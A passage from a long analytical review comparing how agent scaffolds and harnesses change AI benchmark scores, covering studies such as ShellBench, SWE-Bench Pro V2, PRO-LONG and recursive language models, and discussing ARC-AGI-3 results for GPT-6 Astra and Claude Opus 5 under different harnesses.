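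The difference in tools is a bigger problem. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and an editor. Comparisons with ReAct therefore can't separate the effect of how calls are arranged from the effect of the tools' quality. ReAct made 22 tool calls per attempt at Level 2, compared with about 9 and 6 for the others, but browsing page by page may take more calls than searching.

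Starace points out that only the other two scaffolds can be compared cleanly. Opus's scores with those two were 1 point apart at Level 2, excluding lost attempts, so nearly all of its 28-point gap is between scaffolds with different tools. Haiku scored 26 points higher with the rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher without it. A possible reason for Haiku's result is that a weak model writes a poor plan, which planner-then-executor never revises.

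Starace's prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold failed in the main result, but it holds within the Claude family at Level 2 when the tools are equal. The difference there falls from 26 points for Haiku to 3.5 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. Gemini does not fit this pattern, since it is a strong model with a difference of 11 points. The evidence that stronger models are just as sensitive to the scaffold is therefore weaker than the main result suggests, and it only concerns models of about the same generation.

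Another limitation is that Starace disabled private reasoning for every model because the costs of leaving it on were too unpredictable. Asking for a written plan may help more when a model can't reason privately, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

### Small differences on average, larger ones for some models

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, of 12 models in five harnesses. The models were given 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, with three attempts at each of three levels of reasoning effort. One model did not run in one of the harnesses, which left 53,100 runs. The harnesses kept their default tools, so the study compares whole products.

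| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7% | 56.0% | 44.6% | 49.4% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.4% | 35.9% | 36.9% | 37.4% | 41.9% |
| Mean of 11 models | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 42.9% |

The harnesses' average scores are within 2.4 points of each other, and Koc and colleagues conclude that the choice of harness has little effect. But it matters much more for some models than the averages suggest. Muse Wonder Full scored 38.1% in Claude Code and 56.0% in Pi. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi and lost to it by 7.6 in Claude Code, so which of the two ranks higher on a leaderboard could depend on the harness used.

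These differences are larger than chance would usually produce. Koc and colleagues found that a pairing's score typically had a standard deviation of 2 points across the three attempts. Averaging the attempts reduces this to a little over 1 point, so the best and worst of five equally good harnesses would be about 3 points apart. The actual median gap was 6 points for the eleven models that ran in every harness, and 10 points for the five strongest.

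Koc and colleagues also calculated that the model explains 95.7% of the variation in scores and the harness 0.4%. These shares depend heavily on which models are included. The models' averages ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, and such a wide range makes any effect of the harness look small. Among the five strongest models, the harness explains 16.5%.

Some of the score differences between harnesses come from how the agent reports its work. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but only 152 passed, because the answer also had to name the files that supported the decision. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason alone in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues rescored all the tasks without the requirements about sources and outdated information, Codex moved from fourth place to first. A harness that prompts a model to cite its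 files can therefore raise the score without improving the model's choice of restaurant.

OpenClaw, which several of the authors maintain, scored highest, but it led Pi by only 0.01 points. GPT-6.1 Sol graded most of the tasks and was also one of the models tested. Its decisions on individual criteria matched those of human graders about 90% of the time.

### Coding tasks

The coding studies also find small differences for most models, with some exceptions. Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. Each task was run only once, so even the 8-point difference could be noise. The paper also reports a separate count of solved tasks, which is lower than these pass rates imply by up to two tasks, or 4 points.

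With Qwen, the recorded token use per solved task was about 28,000 for Goose and 1.15 million for OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many, but the true ratio is probably much smaller. Goose's figure is its total for all 50 tasks divided by the 24 it solved, and that total works out to only about 750 tokens per turn. This is hard to believe for a program that resends its instructions and a growing transcript with every call. The same calculation for OpenCode gives about 26,000 tokens per turn. Vats and Golev used the total that Goose itself reports, and they acknowledge that differences in accounting may contribute to the gap.

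*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used more tasks and more closely matched conditions. It tested three models on 642 repairs and changes to real software projects, with a limit of 50 minutes per task. The mini-swe-agent scaffold offered only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode added tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Difference between best and worst, in points |
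|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved almost every task, so changing the scaffold could barely raise their scores. Inkling solved fewer. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a difference of 22 percentage points. Token use varied far less than in Vats and Golev's comparison. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every scaffold.

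Across the individual results in Dan and colleagues' study, the scaffold explains only 0.3% of the variation. Pass-or-fail results produce small shares even when scaffolds differ noticeably. If one scaffold solved 45% of the tasks and another 55%, the choice between them would explain just 1%. The task explains 32% of the variation, and 65% is unexplained. Because each pairing had only one attempt per task, the unexplained part mixes luck with real effects that differ from task to task, such as a scaffold that helps with one repair and hinders another.

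More elaborate scaffolds can also do worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares mini-swe-agent with Codex, OpenHands and Pi on 58 chains of coding requests, using four models. None of the other three harnesses raised any model's score above its mini-swe-agent result, and scores were clearly lower in five of the twelve comparisons, although each pairing had only one attempt.

Other comparisons show larger effects. *Claw-SWE-Bench* reports substantial differences between its seven harnesses with the model held fixed, and Hermes had the highest average with all three models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened part of SWE-bench, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. These differences are between the highest and lowest scores, so they include some luck,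 but they are large enough to matter when comparing models that are a few points apart.

### Small models on a laptop

The largest effects appear with small models. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested their harness of the same name against three others, using four models that run on a personal computer. Each of the 18 tasks required the agent to produce a file, which a program scored from 0 to 1. Mingbird averaged 0.886, and the others averaged 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. With a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, Mingbird scored 0.821 and the next-best harness scored 0.271.

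Many of the rival harnesses' failures came from stopping too early rather than from wrong answers. With the Gemma model, 53 of their 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although they had at least ninety, and 31 scored zero. One harness never called a tool in 21 of its 72 runs across the four models. Wang and Huang conclude that small models need a program to alert them when a task is unfinished, whereas a large model can recognise this itself.

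The comparison favours Mingbird in several ways. Wang and Huang designed both the harness and the tasks, and they ran everything on Windows with a small context window and the models' reasoning switched off. According to their own description, the rivals were designed for large cloud models and Unix-like systems. The result shows how badly a harness can suit a model, but not that Mingbird would help a large model.

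A follow-up, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), shows that a single run can misstate how much better one scaffold is than another. Mingbird beat Goose on most tasks at each of three model sizes, and this ordering held when the researchers repeated the runs. The size of an advantage was much less stable. With a 3.7-billion-parameter model, Mingbird led Pi by about 0.05 in the first run (0.762 to 0.714) and by 0.33 in the second (0.822 to 0.493).

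### Five scaffolds or five attempts

Two scaffolds with the same score may solve different tasks. In *ReCreate* (2026), Hao, Wang and colleagues design scaffolds automatically by having one agent read another's logs and rewrite its scaffold. In a comparison on one model, five scaffolds reportedly solved 184 software issues between them, while the best alone solved 147. This does not necessarily mean that each scaffold brings out abilities the others miss, or that choosing the right one for each issue would solve 37 more.

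But five runs with one scaffold would also solve more issues between them than the best single run. Suppose that a model always solves 100 issues, solves each of another 86 half the time, and never solves the rest. In five runs with the same scaffold, it would solve an average of 143 issues per run and about 148 in the best run. The five runs together would solve about 183, because the model has only a 1 in 32 chance of failing all five times on an issue it solves half the time. These numbers nearly match the reported ones, even though the example uses only one scaffold.

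Repeated runs of a single scaffold can produce a gain this large in practice. In *ShellBench*, the average score for a single attempt was 44.4%, but at least one of three attempts succeeded 61.2% of the time, with the same model, harness and effort setting. That is a relative gain of 38%, compared with 25% in the five-scaffold comparison. The tasks are different, so this doesn't prove that the 37 extra issues were luck. Testing that would require running the best scaffold five times and comparing its combined total with that of the five scaffolds run once each.

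The same caution applies to any count of tasks that a model solves in only one of two scaffolds. In Dan and colleagues' comparison, GLM-5.3 solved 15 tasks only in mini-swe-agent and 20 only in OpenCode, so the totals differ by 5 even though the results differ on 35 tasks. Some of those 35 differences may reflect real strengths of one scaffold, and others would probably change if GLM-5.3 were run again in the same scaffold.

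### Safety scores

A scaffold could also change how safely a model behaves. Starace cites one of the largest controlled studies of this question, by David Gringras (2026), which made 62,808 observations on safety benchmarks across six leading models and four ways of deploying them. Scaffolds had small effects when the evaluation format stayed the same. But a scaffold may change the format by turning a multiple-choice question into one that calls for a written answer, and a model that picks the safe option from a list may not produce it unprompted.

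Koc and colleagues found a similar pattern in how often runs failed a safety requirement. The model explained 75.5% of the variation and the harness 4.7%. Agents in Claude Code failed 3.0 percentage points more often than those in Codex, but the difference shrank to 0.5 points among runs that left files behind. Some requirements also measure completeness. In one task, the agent had to make sure somebody would collect a child from school, and an answer that never mentioned the child failed.

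These results are reassuring about ordinary tasks, but they provide little evidence about dangerous abilities. A scaffold that doesn't change whether an agent respects a user's privacy may still affect whether the agent could carry out a cyberattack, for example by giving it better tools.

### Taking a scaffold apart

These comparisons all show that a score measures a model and its scaffold together. They don't show the best score a model could reach, since the researchers tried only three to seven scaffolds. The best scaffold also changes from test to test. Hermes led with every model in *Claw-SWE-Bench* but was level with three other harnesses in *ShellBench*.

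These comparisons also don't show which part of a scaffold made the difference, because the prompts, tools and stopping rules all change at once. Finding that out requires changing one part at a time. Wang and Huang did this with the checks that Mingbird runs when a model signals that it has finished. They switched off five of the six checks on 18 new tasks, with three repeats, and the average score fell by 0.152, with an uncertainty range of 0.064 to 0.246. Putting the same instruction in the task text did not close the gap, so the model needed a program to run the checks and return it to the task.

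Even this experiment doesn't settle whether the ability came from the model or from the checks. The model may already have had the ability and stopped too early without them, or the checks may have supplied information about the file that it could not have worked out.

Logs sometimes show whether the model or the scaffold caused a failure. Hao and colleagues describe coding agents that saved their changes to the project's history before submitting them, so the submitted repair was empty. The model had written the repair, but the scaffold failed to submit it. Adding a single reminder to inspect the submission before sending it raised the pass rate by more than 2%.

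## One benchmark in detail: ARC-AGI-3 scores under different scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar video games. It has an unusually full public record of one model playing the same games in different scaffolds. At maximum reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 98.6% in another. The two scaffolds differed mainly in how much the model could remember from one move to the next.

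### The games and the score

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, released the games in March 2026. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On every turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and then sees the new grid. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only those that at least two people completed.

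The score counts actions. If a roughly median human player needs *h* actions for a level and the agent needs *a*, then

level score = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)^2)

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Levels are weighted by their number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. In a game with six levels, an agent that completes the first three at human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or about 29%. The final score is the average over all games, with each game capped at 100%.

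Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can think for any length of time, or run as much code as its scaffold allows, without lowering its score. This makes the benchmark sensitive to scaffolds, because anything that helps a model work out its moves in advance saves actions.

The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition. ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of how hard the public games are. *ARC-AGI-3* describes them as materially easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. This matters because most results with elaborate scaffolds come from the public games.

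### What the model remembers between moves

ARC Prize originally said its official leaderboard used no harness. It now calls the minimal program behind those scores the Standard harness. The program passes the model's moves to the game and returns the new grid to the model, so it counts as a small scaffold here. Its prompt says that the model is playing a game, that the goal is to win, and that the model's entire reply will carry over to the next turn. The model has no tools, but it can keep notes in its replies.

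GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard, although it had completed the video game Pokémon FireRed in another scaffold. The older GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of Sol's low score to two features of the harness.

The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans and insights that had led to them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, that limit leaves room for only about 42 grids. On a level that takes a human 50 moves, ARC Prize allows an agent 250. By the end, an agent that used all 250 could no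 longer see most of them, except for whatever it had copied into its notes.

OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and Codex. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's earlier private reasoning available to later calls. The developer's program sends the previous response's identifier with each request, and OpenAI's servers restore the reasoning to the model's context without showing it to the developer. The second, compaction, summarizes older context, so a rule that the model discovered early on can stay in the summary after the grids themselves are removed.

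On the 25 public games, the two settings together raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens, so more thinking can't explain the improvement. It spent less time on each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI published no separate scores for the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

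### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

ARC Prize's own tests of Astra in September 2026 are stronger evidence because they used the semi-private games. ARC Prize used both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives the score and cost at six levels of reasoning effort.

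| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

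At every effort level, the higher-scoring run also cost less. Let the set *S* contain these twelve setups and let the budget *B* be $26,098, the cost of the Standard run at maximum effort. That run's elicitation gap is then 37.2 points, because the adapter run at high effort reached 99.9% for $18,817. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, including public games, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

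Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the adapter, where every score was too close to 100% to show whether effort still helps. A model that loses its earlier reasoning may benefit more from reasoning at length on each turn, because it has more to reconstruct.

Strangely, "low" scored 17.7 points below "none" in the Standard harness, and ARC Prize does not explain why. It runs each setting only once, so chance may account for part of the difference, though this is a lot to attribute to chance over 55 games. Astra may also have done its thinking in the visible reply when private reasoning was off, and in private at low effort. The harness keeps the visible reply but not the private reasoning. If so, the "none" run had no private reasoning for the adapter to retain, and the gain of 61.5 points at that setting must have come from compaction or some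 other difference between the harnesses.

A more mundane possibility is that Astra reasoned in the "none" runs despite the setting, since testers cannot always switch off a model's reasoning. The Standard score and cost for "none" look similar to those for "medium", which fits this explanation. If Astra did reason, neither figure in the row, including the 96.7% in the adapter, shows what it can do without reasoning.

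TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which many reports compare, come from different harnesses, and that the comparable score for Astra is 62.7%. That is still far above Sol's score with the same limits on memory, perhaps partly because Astra takes good notes. ARC Prize found that it recorded objects, rules and plans in its own compact shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The Standard harness therefore measures how well a model writes notes for itself as well as how well it works out the games.

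### A log file and a programming language

Another approach is to turn the player into a coding agent. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that writes every grid, action and result to a log file and never summarises it. The model searches the log with text-search commands or Python programs it writes. The log of a single game can exceed 320,000 lines, far more than a context window can hold, but the model reads only the parts it looks up.

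PRO-LONG is compared with a strong baseline, the same coding agent with the same tools, including Python and the ability to save its own notes, but without the log. In five runs over the public games using GPT-5.5 and 500 actions per game, the baseline scored 24.0% and PRO-LONG scored 41.2%. The average gain across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 was 18.0 points.

Fox and colleagues also varied the tools while keeping the log. With only a tool for reading files, GPT-5.5 scored 23.1%, slightly less than the baseline with no log. Text search raised the score to 27.2%, Python to 38.3%, and tools for writing and editing files to 41.2%. So the log was of little use until the model could search and analyse it with code. The model's own notes mattered much less. Deleting its saved files after every call lowered PRO-LONG's score by only half a point, compared with about four points for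 the baseline.

The log helped most in games where the player cannot work out the rules from the current grid. In M0R0, for example, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. The agent with the log wrote a simulation of the game and ran breadth-first search over the positions of both blocks, which found routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, while the baseline averaged 34.2%. The model wrote the search program itself and Python ran it, whereas a human supplied the breadth-first search in the theorem about scaffolds and graph search.

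With a limit of 2,000 actions, Fable 5 in PRO-LONG averaged 94.6%. Taking the better of two attempts at each game raised this to 97.4%, although several games had only one attempt. Like pass@k, this selection requires knowing the true score of each attempt. It can raise scores a lot when results vary between runs. For example, GPT-5.5 went from 41.2% on a single attempt to 60.1% on the best of five with the same scaffold.

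These results complicate an earlier finding. ARC Prize had asked researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. A harness from the same group at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87, but left it at 0.0% on another, BP35. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as clear evidence that specially engineered harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. PRO-LONG appears to be more general, since its average of 97.4% over 25 games means it scored at least 35% on every game, including BP35. But that result used a newer model, and Fox and colleagues tested PRO-LONG only on public games.

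### Claude Opus 5 at 30% and at 99.95%

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a verified score of 30.16% for Opus 5 in July 2026. After Astra's release, the team behind Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, reported 99.95% with the same model in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. Their scaffold is based on PRO-LONG's log design and includes file tools, text search and a command line. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over 25 games and completed every level.

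The two scores are not directly comparable. ARC Prize used the 55 semi-private games and gave the model no tools. Strands Agents used 25 games, the same number as in the public set, and reported its own result without giving the number of attempts, the action limit or the cost. Anyone can study the public games while designing a scaffold. Those games had also been available for about four months when Anthropic released Opus 5, so material about them could have been in the model's training data.

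Even so, the choice of games probably doesn't explain a 70-point difference. For verified submissions, ARC Prize expects public and semi-private scores to be within 15 points of each other, and Sol's two scores in the Standard harness were 5.5 points apart. It would be better to compare the 99.95% with Opus 5's score on the same 25 games in the Standard harness.

Other developers have reported similar results. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports a perfect score for an agent based on GPT-5.6. Agno, which published that report, acknowledges that the perfect runs reused lessons the agent had saved during earlier runs. Those runs therefore did not test how efficiently the agent learns an unfamiliar game, which the benchmark is meant to measure.

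A model with memory and code execution can still score poorly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an adapted version of OpenClaw, which has both, at 5.2% on the public games in May 2026.

### Which gains are revealed, composed or imported

The gain from retained reasoning and compaction is mostly revealed ability. The two settings let the model keep using conclusions it had already reached, which the test setup had been discarding. They give it no new tools or information about the games. Compaction also involves some composition, since later moves depend on a summary of earlier ones. But winning a game takes many calls in either harness, so composition alone does not distinguish the two harnesses.

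PRO-LONG's gain over its baseline is mainly composed. The program keeps the record, and the model decides what to look for and writes the code to find it. Python is an imported component that is valuable because it can check thousands of positions exactly, but it contains no knowledge of the games. The prompt also imports some human knowledge. It states that a higher score means a cleared level and that most games limit the number of steps, and it suggests grouping connected cells into objects. The baseline received the same hints, so they do not explain the 18-point gain, but they may explain some of the much larger difference between coding agents and the Standard harness.

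Some very high scores clearly depend on knowledge from outside the model being tested. ARC Prize built a "Human Intelligence Harness", designed to contain as much human knowledge of the games as possible, which scored 95.3% on the public set. ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% by replaying human games, which requires no ability from a model. In Bedi's report, the small model gemini-3.7-flash scored 96.42% with manuals that GPT-5.6 had written while playing. Much of that ability came from GPT-5.6, the stronger model, although gemini-3.7-flash still had to understand and apply the manuals.

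### The dispute over the right test

ARC Prize wants to measure how a model copes with a new kind of problem without help prepared in advance. A minimal common interface gives every model the same information and lets it decide what to write down. Without one, each company could choose its own test conditions, including features whose contents outsiders cannot inspect, and a higher score might reflect better engineering around the model. *ARC-AGI-3* also argues that the most general scaffold ideas eventually become part of the models, as chain-of-thought did with OpenAI's o1. If so, good models should need less outside help over time, and Astra's progress in the Standard harness is consistent with this.

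OpenAI argues that the Standard harness tests its models under conditions it neither trains nor deploys them for. Its models learn to reason privately with access to their earlier reasoning, and they work that way in ChatGPT and Codex. The two settings are not specific to ARC-AGI-3, and any developer can use them. The comparison with humans also supports OpenAI on this point. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they could remember what they were thinking one move earlier.

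OpenAI has the stronger case if the aim is to find out what a model can do. The same weights scored 98.6% with better memory, so 62.7% cannot be the limit of Astra's ability. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing companies' models, provided the common interface does not disadvantage some of them, but that is disputed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a disagreement over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

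François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded by ruling out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepting general settings available to every user. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he considered acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize has since adopted both harnesses as separate, labelled test conditions. The labels matter for comparisons like the one in The Decoder's headline, where Sol's 38.3% came from the public games with both settings switched on and Opus 5's 30.2% came from the semi-private games in ARC Prize's official test.

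## Demonstrations: systems that solve what the model alone did not

The comparisons so far were between existing scaffolds. Developers also build systems to reach one particular result, such as a gold-medal score in a mathematics competition, and publish them when they work. If the grading is sound, such a demonstration proves that the system can do the task, but it doesn't show which parts of the scaffold were needed or how many other designs the developers tried first.

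The choice of baseline also matters. A single call to the bare model gives the score that a simple test would have produced. Comparing the system with many calls at the same total cost, plus a simple way to choose among the answers, shows whether the design adds anything beyond the extra spending. Repeated sampling with a good verifier can raise a score a lot by itself. Most of the systems below are compared only with one call or one short run.

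### Recursive language models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, propose a scaffold for very long prompts. It keeps the prompt outside the model and lets the model write code to examine it. A run goes as follows:

1. The scaffold starts a Python session and stores the whole prompt there as a variable, a named piece of text that code can search and cut up.
2. It calls the model and gives it only the length of the prompt, a short extract from the beginning, and instructions for using the session.
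3. The model replies with code, for example to print the first page or to find every mention of a name.
4. The scaffold runs the code. It adds the code and a shortened version of the output to the model's history, so the history stays small.
5. The code can also call a language model on any piece of the prompt. It can do this in a loop, so a few lines may start thousands of calls, and the replies go into new variables.
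6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model puts its answer in a variable called Final, which the scaffold returns to the user.

In the basic version, the calls in step 5 go to a plain model. In deeper versions, each of these calls gets its own Python session and can make further calls, which gives the method its name.

One of the tests, OOLONG-Pairs, shows why this might help. The prompt is a long list of questions from many users, and a typical task is to list every pair of users who have both asked about a number or a place. The list has no labels to identify those questions. The model can use sub-calls to label the questions in batches, then write a few lines of Python to form the pairs. In one run, the answer contained 10,731 pairs.

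The table gives results for GPT-5, with the average cost per task where Zhang and colleagues report it. The last column gives results for the coding agent OpenCode with the prompt saved in a file.

| Test | Input, in tokens | GPT-5 called directly | Recursive scaffold, no sub-calls | Recursive scaffold with sub-calls | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA (questions about a codebase) | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0% ($0.13) | 58.0% ($0.18) | 62.0% ($0.11) | 64.0% |
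| BrowseComp-Plus (research in 1,000 documents) | 6 to 11 million | 0.0% | 88.0% ($0.44) | 91.3% ($0.99) | 94.0% |
| OOLONG (labelling and counting entries) | 131,000 | 44.0% ($0.14) | 36.0% ($0.37) | 56.0% ($0.43) | 52.0% |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1% ($0.16) | 43.9% ($0.69) | 58.0% ($0.33) | 4.8% |

GPT-5's 0% on BrowseComp-Plus is weak evidence of its ability, because the documents did not fit in its 272,000-token context window. Some of the CodeQA prompts did not fit either. On both tests, OpenCode did slightly better than the recursive scaffold, which lost only 3 or 4 points when its sub-calls were removed. Most of the gain on these tests comes from letting the model search a text that it can't read in full, which an ordinary coding agent can also do.

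OOLONG-Pairs is more interesting because the prompt fits easily in the model's context window. Its score is high only if the answer includes most of the correct pairs and few wrong ones. GPT-5 scored 28.4% with a code tool and sub-calls but with the prompt in its context window, 43.9% with the prompt stored as a variable, 58.0% when it could also make sub-calls, and 76.0% with three levels of recursion. Part of this gain is imported from Python, which can write out thousands of pairs instantly, whereas the bare model has to produce each one token by token. Much of the rest is composed, and it did not come from a stronger model, because the sub-calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini. The test has only 20 queries, so the exact figures are uncertain.

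On OOLONG, the scaffold scored 12 points higher than a direct call at three times the cost. Zhang and colleagues do not include a majority vote over three direct calls as a baseline, though it would cost about the same. Repeating the call would probably not help on OOLONG-Pairs, where a direct call scores almost zero. The median scaffold run cost less than the median direct call, but a few runs went on for a long time without finding an answer and raised the average.

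The scaffold consistently beats a direct call only when prompts are longer than about 16,000 tokens. Without sub-calls, it did worse than a direct call on OOLONG. The open model Qwen3-Coder scored 36.0% on OOLONG when called directly, 48.0% with one level of recursion and 26.0% with two. The score fell at two levels because the model often made mistakes in its code, and each further level added more of them. The much smaller Qwen3-8B struggled to write the necessary code.

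People also supply some of the strategy. The instructions include worked examples of how to split up a long text, such as going through a book section by section. Such examples greatly improved GPT-5's results on OOLONG, even when they were unrelated to the task.

### The "mismanaged geniuses" hypothesis

Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) generalize from results like these in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, proposing that today's best models are "severely underutilized due to sub-optimal use of individual language model calls". They think the models are already good enough for the next leap in capabilities, and that the bottleneck is how systems divide the work among calls. Zhang made a similar argument about six weeks earlier in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*.

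Models do well on inputs similar to their training data and worse on unfamiliar ones, including very long ones. The three authors therefore argue that a good way of splitting a long task would give each call a familiar kind of piece, and that working out the split should also be a familiar kind of task. Such a system could solve problems unlike anything in the training data without giving any single call an unfamiliar input. Most current scaffolds rely on people to choose the split, which the authors think people do poorly. They expect more from training models to divide up work themselves than from making models larger.

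In one example, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had to find specific items in texts of a million tokens. It solved almost none of the tasks in the recursive scaffold, but solved all of them after training on a much simpler version with short texts. Because training changes the weights, this shows that a small model can quickly learn to manage its calls, not that it already could. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. In its experiments, models trained to solve each subtask in a separate context stayed accurate on problems much longer than those in training, while models that kept everything in one transcript did not.

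The hypothesis is hard to test as it stands, because one can blame any failure on a poor split of the task. It is also too easy to satisfy if every split counts, because the instructions for splitting the task could contain most of the solution. A test therefore has to specify whether the split comes from the model itself, from someone who knows the subject, or from someone who has studied the benchmark.

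### The LongCoT exercise

In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab tested the idea on LongCoT, a benchmark by Motwani and colleagues that seemed to count against it. Its problems are made of many smaller ones, and later parts depend on the answers to earlier parts. Models can solve the parts separately but often fail on the whole. Motwani and colleagues also found that recursive language models mostly did worse than the same models called directly, and concluded that the approach is poorly suited to problems with such complicated dependencies.

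Zhang and Khattab used LongCoT-mini, an easier version with 500 problems. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% when called directly and 50.6% in the recursive scaffold, but in the scaffold it did far worse in mathematics and computer science. They read the logs and found that most of these failures were timeouts. The model had tried to solve a part by brute force in Python, which crashed the session. When it gave a part to a sub-call, it rarely checked the answer.

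They then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read the logs overnight, write tips for avoiding these mistakes, and run the test again. Under the tips, a sub-call first lists the parts of the problem and their dependencies without solving anything. Further sub-calls solve the parts in order, and the main model checks and saves each answer before any other part uses it. The main model must not do any of the mathematics itself, even in code. With these tips, GPT-5.2 solved 65.6%.

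| Subject | Called directly | Called directly, with tips | Recursive scaffold | Recursive scaffold, with tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 37.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 27.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 32.0% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 30.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Overall | 38.7% | 28.6% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

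About four fifths of the improvement from 38.7% to 65.6% comes from logic and chess. Zhang and Khattab say that Motwani and colleagues had already pointed out that a coding environment inflates scores in these two subjects, because the model can write a program to solve the puzzle. The average over the other three subjects rose from 34.5% to 43.3%. The tips mostly reversed the drop in scores that the scaffold had caused in mathematics and computer science.

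The main objection is that Claude Code wrote the tips after studying runs on the same problems that later produced the 65.6% score, and the tips describe how LongCoT problems are built. This breaks METR's rule about tuning on separate tasks. Part of the ability was therefore imported from knowledge of the benchmark and from another company's model.

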